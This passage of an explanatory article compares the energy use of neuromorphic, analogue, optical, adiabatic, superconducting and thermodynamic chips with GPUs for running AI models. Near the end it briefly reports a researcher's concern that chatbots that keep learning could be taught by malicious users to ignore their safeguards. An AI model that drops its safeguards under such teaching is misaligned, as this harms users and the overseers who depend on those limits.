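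In spiking mode, SpiNNaker2 can match its power use closely to the workload. In a test that recognised hand gestures, each processor raised its voltage only when many spikes arrived, which saved 28 per cent of the energy. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that SpiNNaker2 used less energy than a GPU for the computation itself, but 10 to 100 times as much for loading the network and reading the results.

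Software is another obstacle. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists software, training and a lack of suitable applications as the main obstacles for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. Researchers mostly train spiking networks on GPUs, which don't benefit when neurons are inactive between spikes. On one GPU, the 194-million-parameter spiking language model in *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) used about 2.8 J per token, three times as much as a GPT-2 model of similar size.

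### Multiplying with currents and light

Analogue in-memory computing avoids both moving the weights and multiplying them digitally. A grid of wires has a memory cell at each crossing, and the cell's conductance G stores a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages V to the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up by themselves:

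I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + … + G_Nj V_N

A grid of N rows and N columns thus performs N² multiply-accumulates at once, and no weight moves.

The rest of the computer is digital, so each input needs a digital-to-analogue converter and each output an analogue-to-digital one. King and Leleu give worked figures for an optical chip, to which the same arithmetic applies. They assume 0.02 pJ per multiply-accumulate, 2 pJ to convert each input and 4 pJ to convert each output. An N-by-N grid needs N conversions of each type, so the energy per multiply-accumulate is

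0.02 + (2 + 4)/N pJ

The table compares this with King and Leleu's 0.89 pJ for a B200 in FP16 and with the 0.26 pJ implied by Rubin's FP8 rating.

| Grid size | Energy per multiply-accumulate (pJ) | Saving over B200, FP16 | Saving over Rubin, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.40 | 2.3 times | none |
| 64 × 64 | 0.11 | 7.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 256 × 256 | 0.043 | 21 times | 6 times |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.026 | 34 times | 10 times |

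The multiplication alone looks 45 times as efficient as the B200's. For a 256-by-256 grid, conversion removes more than half of that advantage, and comparing with a newer digital chip at the same 8-bit precision removes most of the rest. Larger grids spread the conversions over more multiplications, but errors accumulate along the longer wires, and a layer that doesn't fill the grid wastes part of it.

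Real chips have been less efficient than the calculated value. IBM's HERMES stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo et al., 2023) reports a peak of 63.1 × 10^12 operations per second at 9.76 × 10^12 operations per joule, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. This efficiency is 3.5 times the H100's FP8 rating but only 1.3 times Rubin's, although HERMES uses a much older 14 nm process. Its 64 grids of 256 by 256 cells hold 4.2 million weights, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 1,900 chips.

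Denser memory could fix that. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analogue design that stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre in stacked flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives. At that density, 8 billion weights would take up about 1,700 square millimetres, roughly the area of two NorthPole chips.

Precision is harder to fix. Conductances vary from cell to cell and drift after programming, and the converters round off the sums. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), most language models fell to near-chance accuracy when run unmodified on analogue memory with 4- to 8-bit output converters. The hardware was almost certainly simulated, since the largest model had 14 billion parameters. A correction method that needed no retraining brought the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models to within 4 percentage points of their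 normal accuracy with 6- or 8-bit converters. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters lost more accuracy. The better results for larger models are encouraging, because most other problems with unusual hardware get worse with size.

Optical chips do the same multiplication by passing light through a mesh of tiny interferometers whose settings represent the weights. King and Leleu calculated energy use analytically and tested their networks in simulation, on handwritten digits. The optical versions used much less energy than a GPU but made more errors, because small errors in the phase of the light change the weights. The nonlinear step between layers also takes about three times as much energy per value as on a digital chip.

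### Recovering the energy of a signal

All of these designs still charge wires and then discard the charge. Adiabatic logic tries to get it back. A conventional gate connects a capacitance C directly to the supply voltage V, and half of the CV² it draws turns to heat in the transistor's resistance R. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time T, the current is only CV/T, and the heat is

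(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

Switching half as fast halves the energy lost. With RC at 10 picoseconds, a one-nanosecond voltage ramp loses 1 per cent of CV², compared with 50 per cent for an abrupt switch.

Leakage limits how far this can go, because a slower circuit leaks for longer. The total loss is smallest at about

2CV² × √(R_on/R_off)

where R_on and R_off are the transistor's resistances when it is on and off. If R_off is a million times R_on, the minimum is 0.2 per cent of CV², 250 times better than abrupt switching. In this example it occurs with a ramp of 10 nanoseconds, which would limit the clock to well below 100 megahertz, against 1.83 gigahertz for an H100. An operator would need twenty or more chips to do the work of one, which would cost far more than the electricity they saved.

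The circuits also have to be logically reversible to get the full benefit. A gate that discards an intermediate result can't return the charge, so designers add circuitry that runs the computation backwards and clears each result gradually. The power supply must recover and reuse the charge, usually with a resonant circuit that moves energy back and forth between the supply and the chip. If a tenth of that energy is lost in each cycle, the chip can't cut its energy use much more than tenfold, however efficient its logic is.

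Measured savings are far smaller than the formula allows. AMD used a resonant circuit for the clock signal in a commercial processor but kept the logic conventional. *Resonant-Clock Design for a Power-Efficient, High-Volume x86-64 Microprocessor* (Sathe et al., 2013) reports that the circuit cut the power of the main clock network by up to 25 per cent and the core's average power by 4.5 per cent. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that its first test chip recovered energy from simple circuits, with a saving of less than a factor of two.

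Superconducting logic removes electrical resistance. Its switches are Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors, usually cooled to about 4 kelvin. *MANA* (Ayala and colleagues, 2021) describes an adiabatic superconducting microprocessor whose junctions use 1.4 × 10^-21 J per operation, half of Landauer's limit at room temperature. The junctions operate at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is about 70 times lower, so their energy use is still above it.

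Cooling uses up most of the advantage. Removing one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin takes at least

(300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 70 J

of work, and real refrigerators often need several hundred to a thousand. At a thousand, each junction effectively uses 1.4 × 10^-18 J. A basic gate in this technology has six junctions and so uses about 8 × 10^-18 J, some 12 times less than the most frugal conventional gates in Ho and colleagues' range. Manufacturing is the larger obstacle. MANA has just over 20,000 junctions, while Blackwell has 208 billion transistors. There is no dense memory that works at this temperature either, so the weights of a large model would have to come in from outside, along cables that also let in heat.

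Thermodynamic chips use the noise that conventional chips suppress. Their transistors flip at random with an adjustable probability, which suits programs that draw random samples, such as some image generators. Jelinčič and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* that such a machine could match a GPU on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The figure comes from a model of a complete system, not a measurement, and nobody has shown that a large language model would work well in this form.

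### From small tasks to large models

Energy efficiency gains of a hundred or a thousand times almost always come from tests on small networks with a single user. Both conditions favour the unconventional chip. A small network fits in on-chip memory, and it leaves a large GPU nearly idle but still drawing static power.

The energy saved by running a language model on Loihi 2 depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter model that replaces multiplications with additions. From measurements of an early implementation, they estimated that the chip used 0.405 J per generated token. An H100 running the same model used about 10 J per token. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson used only 0.72 to 1.2 J, and one of them, Qwen, scored much higher on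 language tests.

The H100 result is a poor measure of the chip's efficiency because software overhead left it idle most of the time. It generated 13.4 tokens a second, which requires reading about 10 gigabytes of weights a second, or 0.3 per cent of what its memory can deliver. When the H100 read a long prompt, which lets it process many tokens together, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. When serving 512 users, the B200 used less than half as much energy per token as Loihi 2, even though its model was 86 times as large.

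NorthPole allows a cleaner test because DeBole and colleagues ran models of two sizes on the same chip, both with 28 users and the same length of text.

| | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 16 | 84 |
| Precision of intermediate results | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Tokens per second | 28,356 | 10,341 |
| Power, including servers | about 1.3 kW (estimated) | 10.0 kW (measured) |
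| Energy per token | 0.045 J | 0.97 J |

The estimate for the smaller model adds the idle power of its server to the measured power of its cards. It is slightly low because it leaves out extra cooling. Even so, a model 2.7 times as large used about 20 times as much energy per token. The 84 cards did no more useful arithmetic per second than the 16 did.

One reason is that many cards sit idle. The larger model runs in 81 successive stages, and each user has only one token in progress, so 28 users can keep at most 28 stages busy, or about a third. More users would keep more stages busy, but the chips have no room to store their conversations, and doubling the length of text halved the number of users to 14. Higher precision and five extra servers presumably account for much of the rest.

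On the larger model, NorthPole used 0.97 J per token. A B200 GPU running a model four times as large used an estimated 0.26 J per token at the wall, so NorthPole used about 15 times as much energy per weight. However, NorthPole answered each user more than 20 times as fast, and the energy gap might narrow or reverse if the GPU had to respond as quickly. DeBole and colleagues do not compare NorthPole's energy use with that of a GPU.

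Patel and Singh find that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier language model, and that the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in everyday use. Language models may be an unfair test, since neuromorphic chips were designed for sensors and robots. Bigger machines don't remove these limits by themselves. Intel's Hala Point has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons. China's Darwin Monkey has 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 W, 100,000 to a million times as much power per synapse as the brain.

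### Should hardware imitate the brain?

Sceptics compare brain-inspired engineering to gluing feathers on an aeroplane, and Olin-Ammentorp accepts part of the criticism. He sees little point in brain-inspired researchers trying to make multiply-accumulate operations more efficient, because chipmakers are already doing that as fast as they can. He thinks they should work instead on dense, cheap memory beside the arithmetic, on learning in place, and on analogue circuits that rarely need to convert signals to digital form.

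The NorthPole results support Olin-Ammentorp's view of memory. The chip eliminated the energy spent fetching weights, but it had too little space for weights and conversations, which left most of its cards idle. He suggests using flash, which manufacturers already stack in many layers. Flash wears out after a limited number of rewrites, so he would use it for general knowledge that seldom changes and keep recent experience in more durable memory.

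Others expect ordinary accelerators to keep adopting techniques that work. These accelerators already use number formats about as coarse as the brain's synapses and memory stacked beside the processor, and NVIDIA's Rubin skips some zeros. NVIDIA also now offers the Groq 3 LPX, an inference accelerator for its Vera Rubin systems. Even spiking networks may not need special chips. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reports that a general-purpose processor with added instructions for sparse data used 2.4 times less energy in FP16, and 4.4 times less in FP8, than the best neuromorphic chip in the comparison. The comparison covers only one layer of one network.

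Published energy-efficiency ratings for 8-bit arithmetic are similar for conventional and unconventional chips. The Hala Point figure is Intel's own claim, reported by All About Industries.

| Machine | Manufacturing process | 8-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 2.7 × 10^12 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 7.6 × 10^12 |
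| HERMES (analogue) | 14 nm | 9.8 × 10^12 |
| Hala Point | Intel 4 | over 15 × 10^12 |

The unconventional chips are energy-efficient for their age, and some would probably be more efficient than GPUs if they were made on a modern process. But a modern process is expensive, and GPUs bring in roughly 80 per cent of AI accelerator revenue, according to figures that Patel and Singh cite, so GPU makers can afford each new process first.

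Scholze and colleagues think AI models are coming to work more like the brain. Newer designs activate only a small part of the network for each token, and GPUs handle such irregular work badly. If this trend continues, it would help event-driven chips, though GPU makers also have an incentive to adapt.

Accelerators have adopted learning in place less than any other part of the brain's design. If each user's model learned separately, a GPU could no longer fetch one set of weights for many users at once, and it would lose the energy savings from batching. Hardware that computes where its weights are stored would avoid this loss because it doesn't need to fetch them.

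It isn't clear how many people want such models. Olin-Ammentorp himself thinks continual learning would be a mistake in commercial chatbots, because malicious users could teach them to ignore their safeguards. He sees more use for it in robots and instruments whose sensors wear out or whose surroundings change. The hardware evidence is also thin. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) reports training a small spiking network on the chip itself at 0.45 W, compared with 13.5 W on a GPU. SpiNNaker2 took nine times as long, so it used about a third of the energy, 27 millijoules per batch against the GPU's 89.
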